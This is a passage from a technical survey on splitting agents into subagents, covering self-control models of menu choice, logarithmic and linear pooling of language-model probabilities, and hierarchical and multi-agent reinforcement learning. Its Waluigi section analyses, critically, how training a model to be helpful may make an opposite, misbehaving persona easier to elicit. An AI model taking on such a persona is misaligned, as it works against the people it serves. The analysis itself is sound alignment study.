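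To tell the two decompositions apart, we need to see what she eats as well as how she ranks menus. Dekel and Lipman show that the two kinds of data together can distinguish random takeovers from costly self-control, even when temptation varies at random in both. In the salad example, we can compare the value of the menu with the average u of the meals she eats from it. If subagents take turns, the two are equal, and for someone who eats the burger half the time, both are 4. If self-control is costly, the menu is worth less than the meals. For someone who always eats the salad, the meals are worth 5 and the menu is worth 4, and the difference is the cost of self-control.

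The comparison is uninformative about a person who never resists temptation. Suppose v for the burger is 0 on half of days and 3 on the others. By Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, she eats the salad without effort when v is 0 and gives in to the burger when v is 3. Her menu and her meals are both worth 4, as they would be if an alter ego had taken control half the time.

### A long-run self and its short-run selves

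*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) turns the planner and the doers into players in a game. Each period has a new short-run self, which cares only about that period. One long-run self enjoys the same things but also cares about the future. In each period, the long-run self moves first and can change the short-run self's preferences, though doing so lowers both selves' utility in that period. The short-run self then chooses what to do.

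Suppose the burger gives 1 unit of pleasure now and 2 of health later, and the salad gives 0 now and 5 later. The long-run self values them at 3 and 5, but an uncontrolled short-run self picks the burger. If control lowers the long-run self's utility by as much as the pleasure it prevents, the long-run self loses 1, the short-run self picks the salad, and lunch is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula gives the same numbers when v is the immediate pleasure.

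Fudenberg and Levine prove that the equilibria of their game match the solutions of a problem with a single decision-maker who subtracts the cost of control from the long-run self's utility. The game also explains why it is easier to choose a good menu than a good dish. A short-run self doesn't care about decisions that affect only later options, so the long-run self loses almost no utility by controlling them. In their savings example, a person who keeps money in a bank and decides there how much pocket money to take out saves as much as someone with no self-control problem.

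They argue that the cost of control should be convex, meaning that each further unit of resistance adds more to the cost than the last. Suppose the cost is the square of the pleasure given up. She still picks the salad over the burger, because the salad is worth 5 − 1² = 4 and the burger is worth 3. Now add a cake with u = 0 and v = 2. The salad is worth 5 − 2² = 1, the burger is worth 3 − 1² = 2 and the cake is worth 0, so she picks the burger. The cake has changed her choice between the other two dishes, even though she doesn't pick it. This can't happen with a linear cost, because adding the cake would then lower the value of the salad and the burger by the same amount.

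Convex costs also violate Gul and Pesendorfer's independence assumption. Suppose she has to choose a dish now but will receive it only with probability ½, and otherwise gets nothing, which is worth 0. This halves all the utilities, so the salad is worth 2.5 − 1² = 1.5 and the burger 1.5 − 0.5² = 1.25, and she goes back to the salad. *Uphill self-control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2010) develops a theory of menus with convex costs that keeps set betweenness and continuity but gives up independence.

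Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, show that the predictions of their 2006 model depend too much on the exact timing of decisions, and even on adding periods in which nobody decides anything. The problem disappears if the short-run selves care a little about the future, so completely short-sighted selves are too simple for splitting an agent.

### Experiments on menus and choices

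Many people accept help with self-control. Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi reported on a plan in which employees agreed in advance to save part of their future pay rises. Of the employees offered the plan, 78% joined, and 80% of those stayed through at least four rises. Both decompositions predict that people will want such a plan, and inertia may explain why they stayed in it, so we can't infer from these numbers how the subagents combine.

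*Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* reports a laboratory experiment that collected both kinds of data. Participants had a tedious task, and the temptation was to read a story instead. They first ranked menus with and without access to the story. A random draw then helped decide which menu each person got, so some people who wanted the story removed still had access to it. Between a quarter and a third of participants ranked the menus as costly self-control predicts, placing the menu with both options strictly below working alone and strictly above reading alone. When given both options, almost all of these participants resisted the story.

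If these people had feared a takeover and judged its probability correctly, a noticeable share of them should have read the story. Their behaviour fits a joint settlement much better. But this evidence covers only one mild temptation in one session, and only the participants with that ranking.

The comparison also assumes that people can predict their own behaviour. In an experiment based on axioms for menu choice, Le Yaouanq found that partial naivety was very common. A naive person overlooks commitments that would benefit her. For example, if an alter ego takes control half the time but she expects this only a quarter of the time, she values the menu with both dishes at 4.5, while her meals average 4. Naivety raises a menu's value above that of the meals and the effort of self-control lowers it, so the two effects could cancel out. An experimenter should therefore also ask people what they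 expect to pick.

Fudenberg and Levine based their convex costs on experiments on mental effort. In one, Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin (1999) asked people to memorize a number with either two or seven digits and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. With the real desserts in front of them, 63% of those memorizing seven digits chose cake, compared with 41% of those memorizing two. The result supports the idea that self-control uses a limited resource. We can't tell from it whether the longer number made resistance harder or a takeover more likely, because nobody ranked menus beforehand.

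### Are the selves only a way of speaking?

Gul and Pesendorfer describe a single person whose preferences stay the same from morning to lunch. She prefers a menu without the burger because she dislikes being tempted, and their theorem doesn't require a second self. Shefrin and Thaler claim only that people behave as if they had two sets of preferences. Fudenberg and Levine accept that we could equally describe their model as one self with two subsystems.

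Bénabou and Pycia reply that the conflict remains in Gul and Pesendorfer's theory. At lunch we need u + v to describe what she does and v to describe what she is drawn to, so the conflict between morning and lunch has become a conflict between two rankings at lunch. This shows that one ranking is not enough, but a single person can have two.

Fudenberg and Levine give a more practical defence, which is that treating the selves as separate systems lets us use evidence from psychology and neuroscience to decide how the selves work. Fudenberg and Levine cite a 2004 brain-imaging study suggesting that short-term impulses and long-term plans involve different areas of the brain, though they call their own model a crude fit. Their view led them to convex costs, which changed the model's predictions about choices. The talk of selves was useful there, even if one person with two subsystems would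 have made the same choices.

The wording matters more when we ask whether removing the burger is good for her. Robert Strotz's 1955 theory treats a person as a series of selves with different tastes, and Gul and Pesendorfer point out that it allows a clear verdict only when every self gains. The self that wanted the burger loses, so under this theory removing an option can never be a clear improvement. Gul and Pesendorfer's own theory treats her as one person, who is better off without a temptation she didn't want in the morning. Both theories can predict the same choices of menu and meal for someone who always gives in, so we can't tell from her behaviour which verdict is right.

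## Splitting an agent given as a probability distribution

We can read the exact probability of every possible next word from a language model, whereas we have to estimate how often a person makes each choice. Suppose a model continues "She made a cup of" with "tea" 50% of the time, "coffee" 30% and "cocoa" 20%, which we write as P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Subagents, each with its own probabilities, recover this agent if pooling those probabilities by a stated rule gives P.

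*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) treats any distribution over outcomes as an agent. The idea comes from active inference, a theory in which an agent predicts the outcomes it wants and acts to bring them about. For example, an agent that likes cats gives a high probability to seeing itself pet one. The paper assumes that there are finitely many outcomes and that every agent gives each one a positive probability.

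### Two ways to pool probabilities

Let the members be P₁, …, Pₙ, with weights β₁, …, βₙ that are positive and sum to 1. The linear pool averages their probabilities:

P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o).

The logarithmic pool multiplies them, with the weights as exponents:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the results sum to 1.

Lee and colleagues liken linear pooling to random dictatorship. We draw one member, with a probability equal to its weight, and that member alone determines the outcome. Linear pooling is a disjunctive decomposition, like the random utility model. Logarithmic pooling is a team decomposition, because every member affects the probability of every outcome.

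Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the logarithmic pool adds up the members' weighted log-probabilities. If we treat log-probabilities as utilities, this is Harsanyi's weighted sum. Many neural networks also combine their parts this way. The last layer of a language model computes a score for each word, called a logit, and a function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total. So if we write the logits as a sum of several contributions, those contributions combine by logarithmic pooling.

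If we allow probabilities of zero, one member can rule out "cocoa" in the logarithmic pool by giving it zero, however probable the others consider it. In the linear pool, "cocoa" remains possible as long as any member gives it a positive probability.

Each pool is the best compromise by a different measure. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q), the average of log(P/Q) under P, measures how far P is from Q, and it usually differs from KL(Q‖P). The logarithmic pool is the distribution P that minimizes the weighted average of KL(P‖Pᵢ), and the linear pool is the one that minimizes the weighted average of KL(Pᵢ‖P).

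### Splitting by tilting

The simplest way to split P is to tilt it one way for one member and the opposite way for the other:

1. Choose an outcome and a factor, such as "tea" and 2.
2. For the first member, multiply the probability of that outcome by the factor, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1.
3. For the second member, divide by the factor instead, then rescale.
4. Pool the two members with equal weights.

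Doubling the probability of "tea" gives (1, 0.3, 0.2), which sums to 1.5, so dividing by 1.5 gives the first member, (2/3, 1/5, 2/15). Halving the original probability instead gives (0.25, 0.3, 0.2), which sums to 0.75, so the second member is (1/3, 2/5, 4/15).

Logarithmic pooling always recovers P from such a split, because the multiplication and the division cancel. Here the square roots of the products are 0.471, 0.283 and 0.189, and dividing by their sum gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The plain average of the two members is also (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so we can't tell from the output whether the members take turns or decide every word together.

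The averages match only because "tea" has a probability of one half. If we start with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and use the same factor, the two pools differ.

| | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.750 | 0.188 | 0.063 |
| Second member | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.143 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.589 | 0.308 | 0.103 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |

This distinguishes the rules only if we know the weights. If the first member has weight 8/15 and the second 7/15, the linear pool is also exactly (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The tilt changed "tea" relative to the other two words but kept the ratio of "coffee" to "cocoa" the same, so both rules can produce the same distributions if we vary the weights.

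When members disagree in more complicated ways, we can tell which pooling rule was used even if we don't know the weights. Suppose Nina has the probabilities (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and Omar has (0.90, 0.01, 0.09), where the first outcome is "tea". Every linear pool of the two gives "tea" a probability of 0.90. Every logarithmic pool gives it a higher probability, because each member assigns a low probability to the other's second choice, which lowers that choice's share of the pool. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool is (0.9375, 0.03125, 0.03125).

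Longer texts can also help tell the two rules apart. Suppose the model names a drink twice. If a linear pool draws one member of the first split of P to write the whole text, the probability of "tea" both times is ½ × (2/3)² + ½ × (1/3)² = 5/18, or about 28%. If both members choose each word together, and the first drink doesn't affect the second, the probability is only ½ × ½ = 25%. But a single agent that tends to repeat itself could also produce the 28%. All these tests assume that we already know the members. If we can choose them freely, either rule can recover any P.

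### Almost anyone can be a member

Lee and colleagues prove that logarithmic pooling can recover any agent from any number of members, all different from each other and from the agent. We can fix the weights in advance, as long as at least two are positive. As with Harsanyi's weighted sum, we can choose all the members but one freely, then choose the last so that together they give back the original agent.

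If we choose Q for one of two equally weighted members, the other must be proportional to P²/Q. Suppose Q favors cocoa, with probabilities (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Then P²/Q is (2.5, 0.9, 0.05), which rescales to about (0.72, 0.26, 0.01). Combining these two members gives back P, which says "tea" half the time, even though Q gives "cocoa" a probability of 0.8.

Linear pooling is stricter than logarithmic pooling, because a member can add probability but can't cancel what another member adds. The model outputs "cocoa" 20% of the time and the enthusiast outputs it 80% of the time, so the enthusiast's weight in a linear pool can be at most 0.2/0.8 = ¼. In a logarithmic pool, that weight can be anything below 1.

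So we learn nothing about an agent from finding some members whose logarithmic pool equals it. Lee and colleagues narrow the possibilities by also requiring every member to be better off in the group than alone.

### The welfare gap

They measure a member's welfare by the log-probability that it gives to whatever happens. The welfare gap compares the average welfare under the pool with the average under the member's own distribution:

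Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o).

Both members lose in the first split of P. The first member's natural log-probabilities are −0.405, −1.609 and −2.015. Their average is −1.089 under P and −0.861 under the member's own distribution, so its gap is about −0.23. The second member's average is −1.089 under P and −1.085 under its own distribution, so its gap is about −0.003.

The first member loses because the pool gives its favourite word a lower probability. The second member ranks "coffee" first, "tea" second and "cocoa" third. The pool moves probability from "coffee" and "cocoa" to "tea", so the second member's loss from the drop in "coffee" and its gain from the drop in "cocoa" almost cancel.

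Lee and colleagues rewrite the gap as

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ),

where the entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is. The divergence is never negative, so a member can gain only if the pool is less spread out than the member's own distribution.

This explains why linear pooling can't benefit some members without harming others. Averaging different distributions produces one that is more spread out than its members are on average. The weighted average of the members' gaps is therefore negative, so at least one member must lose. For example, the linear pool of Nina and Omar with equal weights is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), and each loses about 0.09.

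Logarithmic pooling also fails if there are only two outcomes. A member then gains only if the pool gives its favoured outcome a higher probability than it does, and the pool's probabilities always lie between the members'. If one member gives yes a probability of 60% and the other 90%, the equally weighted pool gives it about 79%, so the first member gains and the second loses. If the members favour opposite outcomes, the pool gives each member's favourite a lower probability than that member does, so both lose.

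With three outcomes, everyone can gain. Nina and Omar's logarithmic pool moves 5.875 percentage points away from Nina's second choice, "coffee". Of these, 3.75 go to "tea", her favourite, and 2.125 go to "cocoa", which she likes least. She gains about 0.04, and by symmetry so does Omar. They gain because they share a favourite but have different second choices, and the pool gives each second choice less probability than the person who holds it does.

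The general proof uses members like these, with one shared outcome and a private outcome for each member, so it needs one more outcome than there are members. But three outcomes are enough for any number of members, because we can replace Nina with several copies that share her weight. The pool stays the same, so each copy gains as much as she did. By continuity, the copies can also differ slightly without anyone losing.

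### When some members must lose

Members that are all close to the pool can't all gain, except in special cases where the tilts have no first-order effect on anyone's welfare. When the tilts are small, the members' weighted gains and losses cancel to first order, so if one member gains, another loses. For example, splitting P by a factor of 1.1 instead of 2 gives gaps of about −0.018 and +0.014.

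Lee and colleagues also prove that some groups of members can never all gain, whatever their weights. Suppose there are three words and three members, and each member says a different favourite word 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. A member gains only if the pool says its favourite more than 90% of the time. The pool can do this for only one word, so at least two members don't gain. The proof in the paper's appendix assumes a minimum weight for every member, but this argument doesn't need one.

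An agent can also gain from pooling without its own subagents gaining. Replacing any member with a group that pools to it leaves the larger pool unchanged. But suppose we split Nina into two equally weighted children by dividing the probability of "cocoa" by 100 for one child and multiplying it by 100 for the other. Nina gains 0.04 from pooling with Omar, while the first child loses about 0.15 and the second about 0.02. We can make the first child's loss as large as we like by using a larger factor, because the pool still gives "cocoa" a probability of about 3% while the child's log-probability for it keeps falling.

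So even if every member benefits at one level of description, the members one level down may not. Lee and colleagues leave open when an agent can be split repeatedly so that every member benefits at every level.

If an agent can be split once so that every member gains, so can every agent sufficiently close to it, because we can adjust the members slightly to match. But an agent that gives all outcomes the same probability has no such split. No member gains from joining it, because no member can be more spread out than that.

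### Is log-probability a measure of welfare?

Everything in the last two sections depends on treating log-probability as welfare. Lee and colleagues justify this by pointing out that most neural networks learn by maximizing the log-probability of their training data. But training changes the model's probabilities to fit a fixed text, whereas the welfare gap holds the member's log-probabilities fixed and changes the frequencies of the outcomes. If people write "tea" half the time, a model in training does best by giving it a probability of one half. A member maximizing this kind of welfare would instead always say its most likely word.

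Nina, for example, could gain about 0.25 without Omar by always saying "tea", six times what she gains from joining him. The gap compares the pool with how Nina behaves alone, which is poor by this measure. Some of the benefit of joining therefore comes only from being less random.

We could also count entropy as part of welfare, since softmax chooses the distribution that maximizes expected utility plus entropy. A member's welfare under the pool would then be −KL(P‖Pᵢ), which is highest when the pool equals the member's own distribution. No member could gain from pooling by either rule, and the logarithmic pool would minimize the weighted total of their losses.

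Even with the original measure, a network's logits don't determine who gains. As with Mia's utilities, we can double Nina's log-probabilities and halve her weight to ¼ without changing her contribution. Omar can keep his contribution the same with a flatter distribution and a weight of ¾. The logits don't change, but Nina now loses about 0.38 and Omar gains about 0.24. To say whether a part of a network benefits, we would first have to decide how much of its contribution comes from weight and how much from strength of preference.

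Log-probabilities also depend on how we count outcomes. Suppose the model writes "tea" and "Tea" 25% of the time each, and "coffee" 30% of the time. If we count "tea" and "Tea" as different words, "coffee" has the highest utility, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. The level of detail affects pooling as well. If we record only whether Nina and Omar say "tea", each has the distribution (0.9, 0.1), and so does their logarithmic pool. If we pool their full distributions first and then merge the other words, we get (0.9375, 0.0625). The order of pooling and merging therefore matters, as order did for the votes in the frame theory.

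An agent may expect an outcome without wanting it, as when a smoker expects to smoke tomorrow but hopes not to. Lee and colleagues let welfare differ from log-probability before they equate the two. When they differ, everyone can gain from pooling even with only two outcomes. Suppose two people each follow a bad habit 90% of the time, and each wants to do what the other does habitually. An equally weighted pool follows each habit half the time, so each person does what they want 50% of the time instead of 10%. The impossibility with two outcomes therefore comes from equating welfare with log-probability, not from logarithmic pooling itself.

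### Luigi and Waluigi

The Waluigi effect is the informal observation that after training a language model to be helpful, people may find it easier to make it behave in the opposite way. Lee and colleagues call the helpful member of the pool Luigi and its opposite Waluigi. They model training as a small change in the weights of fixed members. Two members are opposed if their log-probabilities have a negative covariance under the pool.

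Suppose Luigi gives a helpful reply 80% of the time, Waluigi 20% and a neutral member 50%. Their weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so the pool is helpful half the time. If Luigi's weight rises to 0.2 and the neutral member's falls to 0.7, the pool becomes helpful about 53.5% of the time. To keep the pool at 50%, Waluigi's weight must also rise to 0.2, which leaves 0.6 for the neutral member.

The theorem generalizes this. If Luigi gains enough weight and the output hardly changes, then either an opposed member gains weight or a member on Luigi's side loses some. This result depends mostly on the assumption that the output hardly changes, but people usually train a model in order to change what it does. If training may change the output as much as Luigi's extra weight would, nothing has to offset that weight.

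Waluigi's weight can rise along with Luigi's only if another member loses weight, such as the neutral member in the example or a second opposed member. Lee and colleagues draw attention to a special case where Waluigi is the only opposed member and no other member loses weight. They conclude that Waluigi's weight must rise, but their assumptions contradict each other. The weights sum to 1, so if Luigi gains weight and no other member loses any, Waluigi must lose weight. That moves the output further towards Luigi, so it can't stay almost the same.

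In another theorem, Lee and colleagues compare two ways to reduce the probability of bad outcomes. One is to strengthen Luigi. The other, which they call shattering, is to bring out Waluigi first and then suppress it. For a given small change in the output, shattering reduces that probability more, to first order.

Bringing out Waluigi helps because it adds a new direction in which to adjust the model. The theorem assumes that no combination of the existing members provides this direction and that moving along it affects the bad outcomes. Under these assumptions, the larger set of possible adjustments contains a better one. But a new member that strongly avoids the bad outcomes would add the same direction with the opposite sign, and would help just as much. The result supports having more ways to adjust a model, but doesn't show that any of them must come from a harmful persona. The comparison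 also leaves out the drawbacks and risks of bringing out Waluigi.

### Are the members agents?

Lee and colleagues want a scale-free theory, meaning one that describes parts and wholes in the same terms. *Hierarchical Agency*, a post arguing that AI alignment lacks a good formalism for agents made of agents, also calls for one. In its example of a theory that isn't scale-free, agents vote and the result is a contract, which is not itself an agent. The pooling theory avoids this problem because a pool of distributions is another distribution.

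According to the post, a formalism should also represent intentionality, which is harder to find in a distribution. A weather forecast may give rain a 90% probability, but it doesn't want rain. By Lee and colleagues' definition, it would still be an agent that prefers rain, and we could split it into subagents that prefer rain more or less strongly.

*Notes on Compositional Agency* reports that Ngo proposed a stricter standard in conversation, under which a part counts as a subagent only if it has situational awareness. The notes interpret this as responding strategically to its place in the wider world to advance its purposes. Each member we made by tilting P is three numbers, so nothing in its description could meet this standard. To test for situational awareness, we would have to see how a member's probabilities change with its circumstances, but Lee and colleagues analyse one word at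 a time with the context held fixed.

We know the members of some systems because someone built them. Engineers can train several networks separately and add their logits, and the theorems then apply to those networks and their chosen weights. A single trained network can also be split this way because, by the theorem, any agent can. But Lee and colleagues caution that the members of such a split need not be interpretable, or correspond to any circuit or persona inside the model.

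## Splitting a controller that learns from reward

A language model's next word is a single choice in a fixed context, but a robot's action also changes which situations it will face next. The robot's policy gives the probability of each action in each state of the environment. After every action, the environment moves to a new state and the robot receives a number called the reward. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward the robot gets on average if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

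In reinforcement learning, a controller estimates action values from experience and uses them to improve its policy. If it learns the values of the best policy, it can follow that policy by taking the action with the highest value in each state. Subagents could together give back the controller's policy, its values or just its best actions. Subagents often learn separately, so their combined policy may not be as good as the one the whole controller could have learned.

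### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, split a controller into sub-policies and a top policy that selects which of them runs. This is a disjunctive decomposition. Each sub-policy is part of an option, which consists of:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the top policy may select the option
- a policy, which chooses the actions while the option runs
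- a termination condition, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

For example, an option for opening a door is available wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. The top policy then selects another option. A single action also counts as an option, which always ends after one step.

We can split any policy this way by dividing the states into regions and giving each region an option that follows the original policy until the controller leaves that region. The top policy selects the option for the region the controller is in. This gives back the original policy exactly, however we draw the regions. With 20 states, there are more than 51 trillion ways to draw them, so we can infer almost nothing from the policy about which options the controller has.

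Options can also produce behaviour that no rule from states to actions describes. Sutton and colleagues point out that an option for picking up an object and one for putting it down may require different actions in the same state, so we have to know which option is running to predict the next action.

When a controller uses options to learn a new task, the choice of options matters more. Sutton and colleagues write V* for the best value achievable by choosing single actions, and V*_O for the best value achievable when the top policy chooses only from a set of options O. V*_O is never higher than V*. The two are equal if, wherever the top policy has to choose, some option takes only optimal actions until it ends. We can guarantee this by including each action in O as a one-step option.

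Sutton and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of four rooms connected by doorways. Each room has two options, one for walking to each of its doorways. If the goal is a doorway, a planner using these options finds an optimal policy after two rounds of calculation. A planner using only single-step moves works out the values of just one more layer of cells in each round. If the goal is in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone can't solve the task, because they lead only to doorways. With the four single-step moves added, the planner can solve it and has nearly correct values everywhere after four rounds.

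Including every action keeps the optimum reachable but doesn't guarantee faster learning. The planner has more options to consider, and Sutton and colleagues cite work in which adding longer options slowed planning.

Another solution is to let the top policy interrupt an option. At each step, the controller selects again if that has a higher value than continuing the current option. Sutton and colleagues prove that this never makes the policy worse. In their example, a controller crosses a plane using options that each go straight to a landmark. It takes 600 steps if it visits every landmark on its route, and 474 if it can interrupt its options and cut the corners. The best route with single actions takes 425.

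### When each part does its own job well

The sub-policies in these examples were fixed in advance. If they learn too, each can be the best at its own task while the whole does badly. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) defines two standards for such a controller. A policy is **hierarchically optimal** if it earns the most reward of any policy the hierarchy of subtasks allows. It is **recursively optimal** if each subtask's policy is optimal for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

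In Dietterich's example, a robot starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one. Each move gives a reward of −1. One subtask is to leave the left room by either an upper or a lower door, and the other is to reach the goal. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 moves from the lower one.

Suppose the robot starts 3 moves from the lower exit and 5 from the upper one. The subagent for leaving the room takes the lower exit because it is closer, so the whole trip takes 3 + 6 = 9 moves. The trip through the upper exit would take 5 + 2 = 7. This shorter trip is hierarchically optimal, since the hierarchy allows either exit. But only the longer trip is recursively optimal, because the subagent's task doesn't include what happens after the robot leaves the room.

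To fix this, we can give the subagent an extra reward of −2 for ending at the upper exit and −6 for ending at the lower one. It then compares −7 with −9 and takes the upper exit. These extra rewards are the whole controller's values for the two exits, so the programmer has to guess them or the controller has to learn them. A subagent trained with them is also harder to reuse, because the rewards change whenever the goal moves.

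Badly defined subtasks can trap the robot in an endless loop, which is worse than a detour. Dietterich considers a variant in which the robot can also move west, and the subtask in the right room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most of the right room, a door is closer than the goal, so the subagent there goes back through the door. The subagent for the left room then returns the robot to the right room, and the two repeat this forever.

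A subagent that ignores differences in value between its exit states may make the whole agent behave suboptimally, but storing those values may take a lot of memory because they depend on everything that happens later. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012) describe this problem in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* and show that in many cases a controller can avoid both difficulties by building the exit values from action values at higher levels of the hierarchy.

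The values of a given hierarchical policy are easier to recover than the best policy. Dietterich proves that these values always split into a sum over the levels of the hierarchy. In one example, a taxi needs two actions to reach and pick up a passenger and eight more to deliver them. Each action has a reward of −1, and the delivery earns 20. The value for the subagent that fetches the passenger is −2, and the value of the rest of the trip is 20 − 8 = 12, so the whole trip is worth −2 + 12 = 10.

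### Learning the options

The programmers in these examples chose the options or subtasks themselves. Finding useful ones automatically is still a largely open problem. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), no earlier method using inputs as large as a game screen had been shown to explore well, work out which decisions earned a reward, and generalize, all at once.

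The paper bases its options on the Laplacian representation, which gives each state coordinates that depend on the transitions between states. Neighbouring states get similar coordinates. For example, in a corridor of four cells, the first coordinate that varies is 0.65, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.65 from one end to the other. A sub-policy that always increases this coordinate moves the agent to the end where it is 0.65. This sub-policy is an option derived from the structure of the environment, without any reward.

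*Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) argues that existing methods make options too specific by treating each subgoal as a whole state to reach. An option for fetching a key would then depend on where an enemy was when the controller first found the key. The paper's method learns which parts of the image matter for each subgoal and ignores the rest. In two smaller environments and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, it did better than controllers without options and better than an otherwise similar method that used the whole image. The second comparison is more informative because both methods find their subgoals in the same way.

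### Adding up what each subagent expects

Subagents can each value a different part of the reward instead of taking turns. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) gives each subagent its own reward function and lets it learn its own action values. In this team decomposition, the subagents send their values to an arbitrator at every step, and the arbitrator takes the action whose values have the highest sum.

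The arbitrator needs the subagents' action values because their recommendations alone can leave out a good compromise. Suppose one subagent values left, middle and right at 1, 0.8 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.8 and 1. The first recommends left and the second recommends right, but middle has the highest total value, 1.6.

For a fixed policy, the subagents' action values always add up to the correct total, because the reward is the sum of its parts and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The difficulty is that a subagent's action values depend on what it expects the controller to do later.

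Suppose a controller with two subagents can stop or go on. If it goes on, it must then turn left or right.

| | First subagent | Second subagent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Go on, then left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go on, then right | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Stopping is best, because it is worth 1.2 and going on is worth only 1. But if each subagent assumes that it will choose the action at the turn, each values going on at 1. The arbitrator adds these values to get 2, which is more than 1.2, so it goes on.

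This happens when each subagent uses Q-learning, a standard method that updates the value of an action towards

rᵢ + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′),

where rᵢ is the subagent's reward and s′ is the next state. The maximum means that the subagent plans for its own favourite next action. Another standard method, Sarsa, updates towards

rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the arbitrator actually takes next. If the arbitrator turns left, the first subagent learns to value going on at 1 and the second learns to value it at 0. If it tosses a coin, each learns 0.5. The sum is 1 either way, so the arbitrator stops. Russell and Zimdars show that subagents using Sarsa reach a globally optimal policy, while local Q-learning leads to globally suboptimal behaviour.

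The selfish error depends on how we divide the reward. If we gave the first subagent the whole reward, it would get 1.2 for stopping and 1 for either turn, and the second would always get 0. The subagents would then never disagree, and Q-learning would give the right answer. Both divisions describe the same controller, so this split has the same identification problem as Harsanyi's weighted sum, but here the choice of subagents also affects what the controller learns to do.

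### Controllers that get stuck

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show that selfish planning can make a controller do nothing. Suppose it can wait or reach one of two goals, each worth 1 to a different subagent, and reaching either goal ends the task. With γ = 0.9, each subagent values waiting at 0.9, because it expects to reach its own goal on the next step. The subagents' values add up to 1.8 for waiting but only 1 for either goal, so the controller waits forever and gets no reward. Breaking ties at random wouldn't help, because no other option ties with waiting.

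Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. With γ = 0.4, waiting is worth only 0.8, so the controller goes to a goal. But a low γ makes the controller ignore distant rewards.

They tested this in a maze game with 75 possible fruit positions, where the player earns 1 for each fruit and loses 10 when either of two ghosts touches it. The game has about 10²⁸ states. A subagent for one fruit needs only the player's position and whether that fruit is still there as input, so it has 76 × 2 = 152 states.

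With selfish subagents and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It played almost optimally when γ was lowered to 0.4, or when γ stayed at 0.9 but the subagents predicted the arbitrator's actions. When the experimenters added random noise to the rewards, predicting the arbitrator worked better than lowering γ, even with 100 times the noise variance. The low γ made the rewards for distant fruit so small that the selfish subagents couldn't detect them through the noise.

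Laroche and colleagues also tried subagents that estimated future reward as if all later actions were random. These don't overestimate the sum, but they make the controller too cautious. For example, it will avoid a bridge because random steps might take it off the edge. In the maze, a player built this way failed to collect fruit efficiently near the ghosts.

Laroche and colleagues prove that having subagents predict the arbitrator's actions leads to the optimal policy if every subagent sees the full state. A subagent that sees only its own fruit can't predict exactly what the arbitrator will do about the other fruit, so the guarantee no longer holds. Giving each subagent the full state would restore the guarantee but remove much of the reason for splitting the controller.

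### A team whose members each choose an action

We can also divide the action. One member of a team might control a robot's arm while another controls its wheels, or each might control a separate robot. If the members share a reward, the team has one value Q(τ, u) for each joint action u = (u₁, …, uₙ), where τ is everything the members have seen and done so far.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, state the condition for recovering the team's best joint action from its members' separate choices. Member i needs its own action values Qᵢ(τᵢ, uᵢ), where τᵢ is what that member has seen and done. The individual-global-max condition (IGM) is

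argmaxᵤ Q(τ, u) = (argmax Q₁(τ₁, u₁), …, argmax Qₙ(τₙ, uₙ)).

This means that if every member takes the action it values most, the team gets its best joint action.

The IGM condition is useful even for one robot. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) notes that it reduces the time needed to find the best combination of actions from exponential to polynomial. For example, an arm with seven joints and 11 settings per joint has 11⁷, or about 19.5 million, possible combinations. If the joints' values satisfy IGM, the controller only has to compare 7 × 11 = 77 values.

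In a single situation with a unique best joint action, we can always satisfy IGM by having each member value its part of that action at 1 and everything else at 0. Ties between best joint actions complicate this. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but if they are indifferent between the sides, one might pick left and the other right. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a weaker version of IGM, which requires only that every combination of the members' favourites be a best joint action. The drivers satisfy this version if both favour left.

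### A game where the best action looks worst

The harder problem is to learn the members' values without already knowing the best joint action. The simplest method, value decomposition networks (VDN; Sunehag et al., 2018), assumes that the team's value is the sum of the members' values. This implies IGM because each member can maximize its own term.

Son and colleagues use a game with two members and three actions each to show how this can fail.

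| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

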